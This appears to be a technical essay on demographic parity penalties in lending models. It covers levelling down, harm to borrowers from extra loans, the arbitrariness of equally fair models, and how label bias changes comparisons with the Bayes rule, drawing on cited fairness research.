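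| Shares of a and b | Probabilities in a | Probabilities in b | Population losing a loan | Population gaining a loan | Overall approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 50%, 50% |
| 80/20 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 4% | 4% | 57.5%, 57.5% |
| 50/50 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3.75% | 15% | 18.75%, 30% |
| 50/50 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 1 | 15% | 3.75% | 81.25%, 70% |

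In the third row, group b is bunched just below 1/2, where its density is four times group a's, so four people gain a loan for each one who loses one. In the last row, group a is bunched just above 1/2, and four people lose a loan for each one who gains one. The penalty does not keep the total number of loans constant, so a lender with limited capital would need a separate limit on that total.

Even when equal numbers of people gain and lose loans, a person's chance of getting a different decision can vary greatly by group. In the 80/20 example, 5% of group a lose a loan and 20% of group b gain one. Those who lose a loan have a 50% to 54% chance of repaying, and those who gain one have a 34% to 50% chance.

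Raising λ can only widen these two intervals, so nobody who loses a loan at one weight gets it back at a higher one. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, call the corresponding property for limits on the gap "slack-consistency". They prove that it holds if the lender knows the true probabilities in each group and can use a lottery at the thresholds. Without a lottery it can fail, as it does in the earlier list with three applicants in group a and five in group b. The applicant with a 65% chance of repaying loses her loan once λ exceeds 0.101, then gets it back once λ exceeds 0.568, because the lender then approves everyone.

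Inaccurate scores can cause larger reversals. Nachum and Jiang construct an example in which the scores rank many people wrongly. With no limit on the gap in approval rates, the lender approves 25% of the disadvantaged group. With a limit of 30 percentage points it approves all of them, and at exact parity it approves 75%, so some people gain a loan and then lose it as the limit tightens. The same thing happened when Nachum and Jiang trained linear models on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset on crime rates. In most cases, even the average prediction for a group did not move steadily in one direction.

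### The pull towards the larger group's rate

In the 80/20 example, the groups' approval rates start at 62.5% and 37.5% and meet at 57.5%, much nearer the larger group's original rate. As many people gain approval as lose it, so the overall approval rate stays at 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 57.5%, and at parity each group's rate must equal the overall rate.

If the densities differ, the common rate is still an average of the two original rates, weighted in proportion to π_a/f_a and π_b/f_b. The common rate is closer to a group's original rate when that group is larger or has fewer of its members near 1/2. If the groups in the last row of the table had shares of 80% and 20%, these two effects would cancel and the rates would meet halfway, at 81.25%.

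Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove a stronger version of this pull. They assume that a person's features and group determine the outcome, so every predicted probability is 0 or 1. If one group makes up more than half the population, the most accurate rule with no gap then gives both groups the larger group's original rate. Every changed decision adds one full mistake, and moving the smaller group's rate by a point takes fewer changed decisions, so the lender changes decisions only in the smaller group. If groups a and b make up 80% and 20% of the population and have original rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, a quarter of group b would gain loans and all of them would default.

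The theorem also covers rules that leave a gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions. If the larger group makes up 80% of the population, each group's rate can differ from the larger group's original rate by at most about 2.7 times the permitted gap. At 55%, the factor is 11, so the theorem barely restricts the rates unless the permitted gap is tiny. The result extends to uncertain outcomes, but only with a different loss, which compares each person's chance of a positive decision with their chance of a positive outcome. Under 0–1 loss with evenly spread probabilities, the pull toward the larger group's original rate is only partial.

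Lei and colleagues drew samples in which one group made up 80%. The table shows how often their neural networks predicted the positive outcome, which is a high income on Adult and reoffending on COMPAS.

| Dataset and group | Share | No penalty | Parity penalty | Penalty with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 80% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| Adult, women | 20% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 15.4% |
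| COMPAS, non-Caucasian | 80% | 54.0% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
| COMPAS, Caucasian | 20% | 25.3% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

If densities near the threshold were equal, the two groups' positive prediction rates should have met at about 22% on Adult and 48% on COMPAS. On both datasets, the rates ended up closer to the larger group's original rate, so the pull toward that rate was stronger than equal densities would produce, but not complete. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each dataset, but this doesn't measure how unevenly the changed decisions were split between the groups.

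The pull can help or hurt the smaller group. On Adult, the women's rate of positive predictions almost tripled, while the men's barely changed. On COMPAS, where a positive prediction is unwelcome, the penalty doubled the share of Caucasian defendants predicted to reoffend and barely changed the share for everyone else. In a third experiment, networks predicted gender from photographs, with hair colour as the protected attribute and 80% of the people blond. The penalty raised the share of non-blond people classified as female from 57.3% to 98.8%.

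As a remedy, Lei and colleagues propose a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst case within a set of possible populations. At each step, the algorithm reweights the groups to maximise the penalised loss, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the true group shares. The model then adjusts to lower this worst-case loss. With this method, the two rates met near the midpoint of their original values, and accuracy fell by less than one further point.

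Having the two groups' rates meet at the midpoint isn't clearly better. On COMPAS, the remedy cut the larger group's predicted reoffending rate from 54% to 38%. On Adult, it lowered the men's rate by 9 points and gave women about half the gain they got from the ordinary penalty. A developer who wants more people to get the favourable decision would therefore use the remedy only when the larger group starts with the worse rate.

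Lei and colleagues also simulated four organisations training one model together on the Adult data without pooling their records. One had mostly women in its data and the other three mostly men. With the parity penalty, the shared model was 74.8% accurate for the first organisation. That organisation could have reached 79.0% by training a penalised model alone, so it would have had little reason to take part. The remedy raised the shared model's accuracy there to 79.3%.

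### Levelling down

The levelling-down objection of Mittelstadt and colleagues concerns losses to the better-off group that are not causally linked to any gain for the worse-off group. They propose minimum rates for each group instead of equal rates. The 80/20 example shows how strong the objection can be:

| Rule | Approved in a | Approved in b | Population losing a loan | Population gaining a loan | Error rate |
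|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 28.75% |
| Minimum rate of 57.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% | 29.39% |
| Penalised rule at parity | 57.5% | 57.5% | 4% | 4% | 29.55% |
| Parity at a higher rate | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 5% | 29.75% |
| Parity at a lower rate | 52.5% | 52.5% | 8% | 3% | 29.75% |

With a minimum rate of 57.5%, the lender approves the same people in group b as it does under the penalised rule, but takes no loans away from group a and makes fewer mistakes. The penalised rule takes loans away from 4% of the population only to close the last five points of the gap. If a loan is a benefit and a gap does no harm in itself, the minimum rate makes some people better off without making anyone worse off.

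A lender could also reach parity without denying loans to anyone who would otherwise have received one, by approving 62.5% of each group. The penalised rule instead denies loans to 4% of the population who would otherwise have received them, because this makes the error rate 0.2 percentage points lower.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object more strongly to levelling down when it takes away something valuable in itself. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could detect fewer cancers in one group without detecting more in another. They argue that levelling down in such cases shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and adds to stigma. They also point out that many theories of justice consider how well off people are, while a measure like the parity gap captures only the difference between groups.

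The main reply is that gains to group b may justify losses to group a. This is most convincing when the lender cannot approve more applicants in group b without approving fewer in group a. Under the minimum rate, 61.5% of all applicants get a loan, compared with 57.5% under the penalised rule. If the lender has capital for only 57.5%, each new loan in group b has to replace one in group a. Jobs and university places are often limited in this way. The people in group a who lose their loans are also the ones whom the Bayes rule only just approved, and someone who gives priority to a disadvantaged group could reasonably accept that exchange.

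A second reply is that equal rates matter in themselves, perhaps because a visible gap marks one group as inferior. Closing the last five points of the gap then has some value to weigh against the lost loans. But a lender who relies on this reply should be able to explain why closing them is worth taking loans from 4% of the population, and the penalty weight alone is not a reason.

The right description depends on who is near the thresholds. If nobody in group b lies between the new threshold and 1/2, nobody gains and the rule is pure levelling down. This happened with the two applicants whose probabilities were 0.70 and 0.25. It can also happen in a large population under the assumptions of Lei and colleagues. If outcomes are certain and group b, which has the lower rate, makes up 80% of the population, both rates end at 37.5%. A quarter of group a lose loans that they would certainly have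 repaid, and nobody in group b gains a loan.

If nobody in group a falls between 1/2 and its new threshold, group b gains and nobody in group a loses a loan. When both groups have people between 1/2 and their new thresholds, as in the 80/20 example, the rule transfers loans from group a to group b if the number of loans is fixed. If the lender could make more loans, it could approve the same people in group b without taking loans away from group a.

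### When an extra loan harms the borrower

All of this assumes that a loan is good for the person who gets it, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never got the loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change for someone with repayment probability p is

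75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above 2/3.

If a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, a lender with no fairness requirement will lend only to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. Extra loans to people between 2/3 and 0.8 therefore lose the lender money but raise the borrowers' scores, on average. Extra loans to people below 2/3 lose the lender money and lower the borrowers' scores, on average.

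With the penalty, group b's threshold is 0.8 − w/(2π_b) until the gap closes. If the group's share is 18%, the threshold falls below 2/3 once w exceeds 0.048, or λ exceeds about 0.046. Below 2/3, each further loan lowers the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call the outcome *relative harm* if the group's average score improves less than it would have under the profit-maximising rule, and *active harm* if the score falls.

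"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" estimated score distributions and repayment rates from 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as the rest. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, exact parity lowered the black group's average score, but neither maximising profit nor equalising approval rates among people who would repay did. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the group's average score, because the lender started from a much higher threshold and parity did not reduce it enough to cause harm.

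Under parity, the shared approval rate is closer to the larger group's original rate, so a small disadvantaged group is at greater risk of harm. Liu and colleagues prove that parity causes active harm if the disadvantaged group is small enough and would be worse off on average when approved at the other group's original rate.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a penalty on the absolute gap in approval rates. Until the gap closes, the disadvantaged group's approval rate lies between its original rate and the parity rate, so a modest penalty may help a group that full parity would harm. To find the right weight, the lender has to know how loans affect borrowers. They argue that a lender who knows this could instead directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the simulation, such a lender would lower the threshold to 2/3, or as far as the limit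 allowed.

In the 80/20 example, where the two kinds of error cost the lender the same, the same score changes leave the people who gain loans with lower credit scores on average than if they had been refused. These people, in group b, have an average repayment chance of 42%, so their scores fall by an expected 55.5 points. The people in group a who lose loans have an average repayment chance of 52%, so they avoid an expected fall of 33 points.

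That result depends on the size of the score changes, and a credit score is only one measure of well-being. The simulation assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and it models only one step ahead. Liu and colleagues show that active harm is less likely if the lender has been underestimating the disadvantaged group, because some of the extra loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the lender estimates.

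Researchers have since tried to build delayed effects into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of returning a rule with an unfair long-term impact. A survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), describes methods that train on historical data, estimate the delayed impact from what happened after the decisions, and use that estimate to improve the rule. A lender would have to wait for those outcomes, and some borrowers might be harmed in the meantime.

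### Equally fair models that change different people's decisions

The last two rules in the levelling-down table have the same error rate and no gap, so a developer who checks only accuracy and parity cannot tell them apart, but one takes loans away from 8% of the population and the other takes none away. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in trained models in *When mitigating bias is unfair*.

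On each of five datasets, researchers trained one model for accuracy alone and several others with different fairness methods, tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. For each fair model, they listed the people who received a different decision than they had from the first model. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people who appeared on at least one list appeared on all of them. For the parity methods on a credit dataset, the share was below 2%.

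The low overlap on the credit dataset is weaker evidence that the methods change different people's decisions, because one method changed only about 0.4% of decisions and another about 18%. Even if the second method had changed every decision that the first did, the overlap would have been only about 2%. On Adult and COMPAS, the methods changed much more similar numbers of decisions. An overlap of more than 40% was possible, so the low overlap on those datasets shows that the methods changed different people's decisions.

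Krco and colleagues also ran each parity method ten times. The table shows the percentage of people whose decisions changed in an average run and the percentage whose decisions changed in all ten.

| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient (fairness constraint in training) | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
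| Learned fair representation of the data | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Separate group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Reversal of the least certain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The last two methods, both forms of post-processing, are the closest to the derived rule and were the most consistent across the two datasets. But with adversarial training on COMPAS, fewer than one in ten of the people affected in a typical run were affected in every run, so whether a particular defendant got a different prediction depended largely on randomness in training.

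The exact rule is less arbitrary because it normally gives one best set of decisions at a given weight, but many other sets are almost as accurate. In the 80/20 example, the common approval rate can be anywhere from 52.5% to 62.5% while the error rate varies by only 0.2 percentage points. Random variation between test samples could easily hide a difference that small, so a developer comparing models by accuracy has little basis for choosing among them.

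Krco and colleagues therefore suggest that developers also report how many decisions a method changes and in which direction, how it affects the overall approval rate, and which kinds of people the changes reach or miss. For instance, a method that narrows a gender gap might do nothing for older women.

A developer can also decide in advance which part of the distribution must satisfy parity. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require parity only in the tails of the distribution of numerical predictions, on the grounds that constraining all of it can reduce accuracy and that many concerns about fairness apply only to part of the range. An employer predicting salaries could, for example, require parity only among the lowest predictions.

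## Comparing with the Bayes rule when the recorded labels are biased

The Bayes rule makes the fewest expected mistakes only when the lender counts mistakes against the labels it used to estimate the probabilities. Those labels may be wrong. For example, they might record an earlier loan officer's judgements of who was creditworthy instead of actual repayments, and the officer may have misjudged one group more often than the other. The lender's model then predicts the officer's judgements, and its Bayes rule is the best rule for reproducing them.

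### A lower bound on errors under parity

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members with a positive outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in a + error rate in b ≥ |base rate of a − base rate of b|.

If every decision matched the outcome, a group's approval rate would equal its base rate. Each mistake changes the number of approvals by at most one, so the approval rate and the base rate can differ by no more than the group's error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If the lender leaves a gap of g between the approval rates, this bound falls by g.

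At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. This bound does not depend on group sizes, so the overall error rate can still be low. If the base rates differ by 20 points and group b is 10% of the population, an error rate of 20% in group b adds only two points to the overall rate.

The bound applies to total error, so it can be a poor guide to how much error parity adds. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20% under parity. They add up to 60%, but they already add up to 57.5% under the Bayes rule because repayment is hard to predict. The bound matters most when outcomes are nearly certain. In Zhao and Gordon's extreme case, everyone in one group has a positive outcome and everyone in the other has a negative one. A perfect rule exists,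 but the error rates of any rule with parity add up to 100%.

If the labels are accurate, no amount of data or computing power can get around this limit. If they are biased, it limits only how closely a rule can match the records. Suppose half of each group would repay, but the records list a fifth of group b's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, so under any rule with parity, the two groups' error rates measured against the records must add up to at least 10%. A rule that approves exactly the people who would repay reaches this minimum, because it disagrees with 10% of group b's records and none of group a's, even though it makes no real mistakes.

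### When a fifth of one group's positives are mislabelled

Suppose the probabilities in the earlier example with equal shares, 0.2 to 1 in group a and 0 to 0.8 in group b, come from a lender's records. Group a's labels are accurate, but a random 20% of the people in group b who repaid are recorded as not repaying. Such random flips multiply every probability in the group by the same number, here 0.8, as Sharma and Deshpande (2024) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* Group b's true probabilities therefore range from 0 to 1, and someone in group b with an even chance of repaying has a recorded probability of 0.4. The correct threshold on the recorded probability is 0.4 for group b and 0.5 for group a.

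As before, the parity penalty closes the gap at τ = 0.1, with thresholds of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b. This corrects group b's threshold, but it also raises group a's, which was already right.

| Rule | Threshold in a | Threshold in b | Approved in a | Approved in b | Errors against the records | Errors against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule for the records | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.8% | 27.7% |
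| Penalised, λ = 1/19 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 29.1% | 27.2% |
| Penalised, at parity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Bayes rule for true outcomes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 62.5% | 50% | 29.4% | 26.9% |

A lender who checks the penalised rules against its records will conclude that fairness reduces accuracy, even though both rules make fewer real mistakes than the unpenalised rule. Estimates of the best achievable trade-off have the same problem. The method in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* needs only probabilities and group membership, but its guarantees assume that the probabilities are correct. Applied to these records, it would give an error rate that rises from 28.8% to 30%.

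No penalty weight produces the last row, because the penalty always moves both thresholds. The weight with the fewest real mistakes is λ = 1/19, which leaves a gap of 11 points. Parity also gives group b exactly the right threshold partly by luck. If only 10% of the group's positives were mislabelled, the right threshold would be 0.45, and parity would set it too low.

A lender who knew the rate of mislabelling could correct group b's probabilities directly. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, propose giving extra weight to the group's recorded positives in training. When the true base rates are both 50% and 20% of group b's positives are mislabelled, the weight is 1.5. This moves group b's threshold to exactly 0.4 and leaves group a's unchanged. But they infer the weight from the difference between the recorded base rates, which works only if the true base rates are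 equal.

### When parity recovers the true Bayes rule

A classifier that satisfies parity cannot match the true Bayes rule if that rule approves the groups at different rates. In the table, the true rule approves 62.5% of group a and 50% of group b, so a lender who requires equal rates has to depart from it.

But the penalised rule can differ from the true rule even when the true rule satisfies parity. Suppose both groups have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 20% of group b's positives are again mislabelled. The true rule approves half of each group, while the penalised rule at parity approves 44.4% of each. The penalised rule's threshold is 0.556 for group a and 0.444 for group b's recorded probability, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.556. Its true error rate is 25.3%, compared with 25.8% without the penalty and 25% under the true rule.

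Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* that this pattern holds generally under exact parity. When a fixed share of positives in group b, the disadvantaged group, is mislabelled, the trained rule still satisfies parity among real applicants, because the parity gap depends only on decisions and group membership. However, neither group's threshold is lower than it would be with correct labels, and usually both are higher. The mislabelling would harm only group b if there were no fairness requirement, but under parity it also leads to people in group a being denied loans, which gives the lender another reason to fix the data.

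In this example, a lender could get the same rule by leaving group membership out of the model. If nothing else in the application reveals the group, the model learns an average recorded probability of 0.9 times the true one, so it approves people whose true probability is above 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. This may help explain a result in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Of the techniques it compared in a lending simulation with mislabelled outcomes, only leaving out group membership and enforcing parity by post-processing were effective.

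The thresholds of 0.556 would do no damage if nobody had a true probability between 0.5 and 0.556. Blum and Stangl's assumptions ensure a wide empty zone of this kind:

- the true Bayes rule approves the same fraction of each group;
- it is wrong about each person with the same probability e, below 1/2, whatever the person's group or features;
- the bias affects group b's positives at random.

Everyone's true probability is then either e or 1 − e. Under these assumptions, Blum and Stangl prove that a lender can often recover the true rule from biased data by requiring *equal opportunity*, which means approving people with positive outcomes at the same rate in each group. If group b is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, this works as long as some of group b's positives are labelled correctly.

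They also say that demographic parity fails, but their worked counterexample involves missing records rather than wrong labels. Half of each group is positive, and the positives can be identified perfectly, but half of group b's positives never enter the data. The true rule approves half of all applicants in group b but only a third of those in the data, compared with half in group a. It therefore appears to violate parity, and a lender who enforces parity on that data will reject it.

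Sharma and Deshpande give necessary and sufficient conditions for parity under the same assumptions. When a share ν of group b's positives is mislabelled and no records are missing, their conditions reduce to

2π_b × ν × (1 − e) < 1 − 2e.

Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity reduce to the same inequality, so for this kind of bias, parity recovers the true rule under the same conditions as equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande's general formula also implies that parity recovers the true rule in the counterexample with missing records. This is correct if the lender measures parity among all applicants, but not if it uses only the surviving records, as Blum and Stangl do.

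Suppose the groups are equally large, and half of each group has a 60% chance of repaying while the other half has a 40% chance, so e = 0.4. If 20% of group b's positives are mislabelled, its stronger applicants have a recorded probability of 48%, and the unpenalised lender refuses the whole group. Approving the stronger applicants adds few recorded mistakes, so a penalty with λ above about 0.02 leads the lender to approve them. It then approves the stronger half of each group, as the true Bayes rule does.

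If 40% of the positives in group b are mislabelled, the group's recorded probability falls to 36%, and refusing everyone in both groups achieves parity with the fewest errors. When the groups are equally large, this happens once more than a third of those positives are mislabelled. The limit rises to 83% if group b makes up only a fifth of the population, because refusing the stronger applicants in the larger group a would add too many errors. Sharma and Deshpande also study recurring bias, where each round of labels carries over the errors of the last. Two rounds of 20% mislabelling affect 36% of positives, which is over the limit for equally large groups.

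Most real populations include people near the threshold. Sharma and Deshpande therefore consider a lender who may pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer at a cost. They prove that, under similar conditions, equal opportunity recovers the best decisions for the remaining cases. They also cover models of limited flexibility, provided that small changes in the probabilities would not change which model is best. They acknowledge that their models of bias are too simple to represent historical discrimination accurately.

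### Experiments with added label bias

Liao and Naghizadeh took a set of US credit scores, treated the recorded repayment probabilities as correct, and then lowered those of black borrowers. A lender maximising profit on the altered data would have excluded the whole group even at fairly low levels of bias, but every fairness constraint they tried prevented this. They also flipped labels in the Adult and German credit data. Some models trained with a fairness constraint were then more accurate on the true labels than models trained without one. In a similar test, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping the disadvantaged group's positive labels affected fairness much more than reducing the group's share of the data, and that the flipping lowered the group's true positive rate on every dataset.

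These experiments show what mislabelling would do if it were present. The researchers added the bias themselves, so the results cannot show whether the original credit or income records contain any.

### Arguments against parity as the target

If the labels are accurate and the base rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect classifier. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that approving exactly the people who will repay can hardly count as discrimination. They also point out that a lender can satisfy parity while choosing badly within a group, and may do so unintentionally because it has little data on that group.

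Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity, which a perfect rule always satisfies, as an alternative to parity. They compare the two on the 2003 US credit scores that Liu and colleagues later used to study harm to borrowers. A lender that broke even at an 18% default rate would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under parity. A single score cut-off for all races would keep 99.3%, but black applicants who would repay would find it much harder to qualify than white applicants who would repay. Parity would reverse that disadvantage. The lost profit reflects how far parity moves the thresholds, but does not by itself make the rule unfair. Extra loans to people likely to default can also harm those borrowers.

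Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who satisfies parity but unintentionally chooses badly. The most talented students go into engineering in one culture and finance in another. An employer who looks only for finance graduates could hire equally from both and still miss the best people in the first culture. In another example, an advertiser shows an advert equally often to both groups, but picks members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of the other who are not.

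Parity also conflicts with treating similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority in which nearly all members have low credit scores. A lender that gives them the same chance of a good offer as everyone else must either treat them differently from other people with low scores or make nearly everyone the same offer.

### Arguments for parity as the target

One argument for the parity penalty is that the recorded labels are wrong. Parity then works as a rough correction, and unlike equal opportunity, it can be measured without labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that equal opportunity, their own criterion, needs a reliable outcome measure. Liao and Naghizadeh show that if the records list some of the advantaged group's negatives as positives, a rule trained for equal opportunity generally violates equal opportunity among real applicants, while a rule trained for parity still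 satisfies parity. A lender that relies on this argument should drop the penalty once it has better labels.

Another argument applies even if every label is correct. Dwork and colleagues describe a view behind affirmative action, which is that current measures miss potential people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. On this view, a fair comparison matches the strongest members of one group with the strongest members of the other, even if their scores differ. This argument is more persuasive for a university place, which can develop that potential, than for a loan, which the borrower has to repay regardless of why their income is low.

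Parity can also protect a group from deliberate exclusion. If nearly all members of a minority have low scores, a hostile lender can drive most of them away by making insulting offers to low scorers, while keeping most of its other customers. Dwork and colleagues note that a rule requiring only similar treatment for people with similar scores would not prevent this.

### Facts that would decide between them

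The lender cannot tell from its records whether the labels are biased. In group b, recorded probabilities from 0 to 0.8 are equally consistent with a base rate of 40% and accurate labels, or a base rate of 50% and a fifth of the positives mislabelled. Hardt and colleagues prove a related result about the causes of a difference between groups. In one scenario, the best score uses group membership directly, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. The outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based only on them can tell the two apart.

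The lender therefore needs outcomes that the suspected bias could not have affected. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that ordinary lending does not supply them, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender could instead lend to a random sample of group b's applicants with recorded probabilities near 0.45. About 45% will repay if the labels are accurate, and about 56% if a fifth of the positives are mislabelled. With 400 loans, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two rates. However, the test could harm borrowers who default.

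It also matters how the data went wrong:

| Fault in the training data | Effect on a rule trained for parity |
|---|---|
| Some of group b's positives have negative labels | Parity holds among real applicants, but the thresholds are usually too high |
| Some of group a's negatives have positive labels | Parity holds among real applicants |
| Some of group b's positives are missing | Parity in the data does not guarantee parity among applicants |
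| Group b's features are understated | Parity generally fails once the lender measures the features correctly |

If the fault is mislabelling, the lender should find out whether the corrected Bayes rule approves each group at the same rate and how many people are close to its thresholds. If the rates are equal and few people are close, a parity penalty may come close to the corrected rule without an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Otherwise, correcting the labels will be more accurate.

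If the test loans show that the labels are accurate, the argument from mislabelling fails, but the argument from unequal opportunity remains. Repayment data alone cannot settle the second argument, because it also depends on why the groups' repayment rates differ and on whether a loan would help the people who have had fewer opportunities or leave them with a debt they cannot repay.
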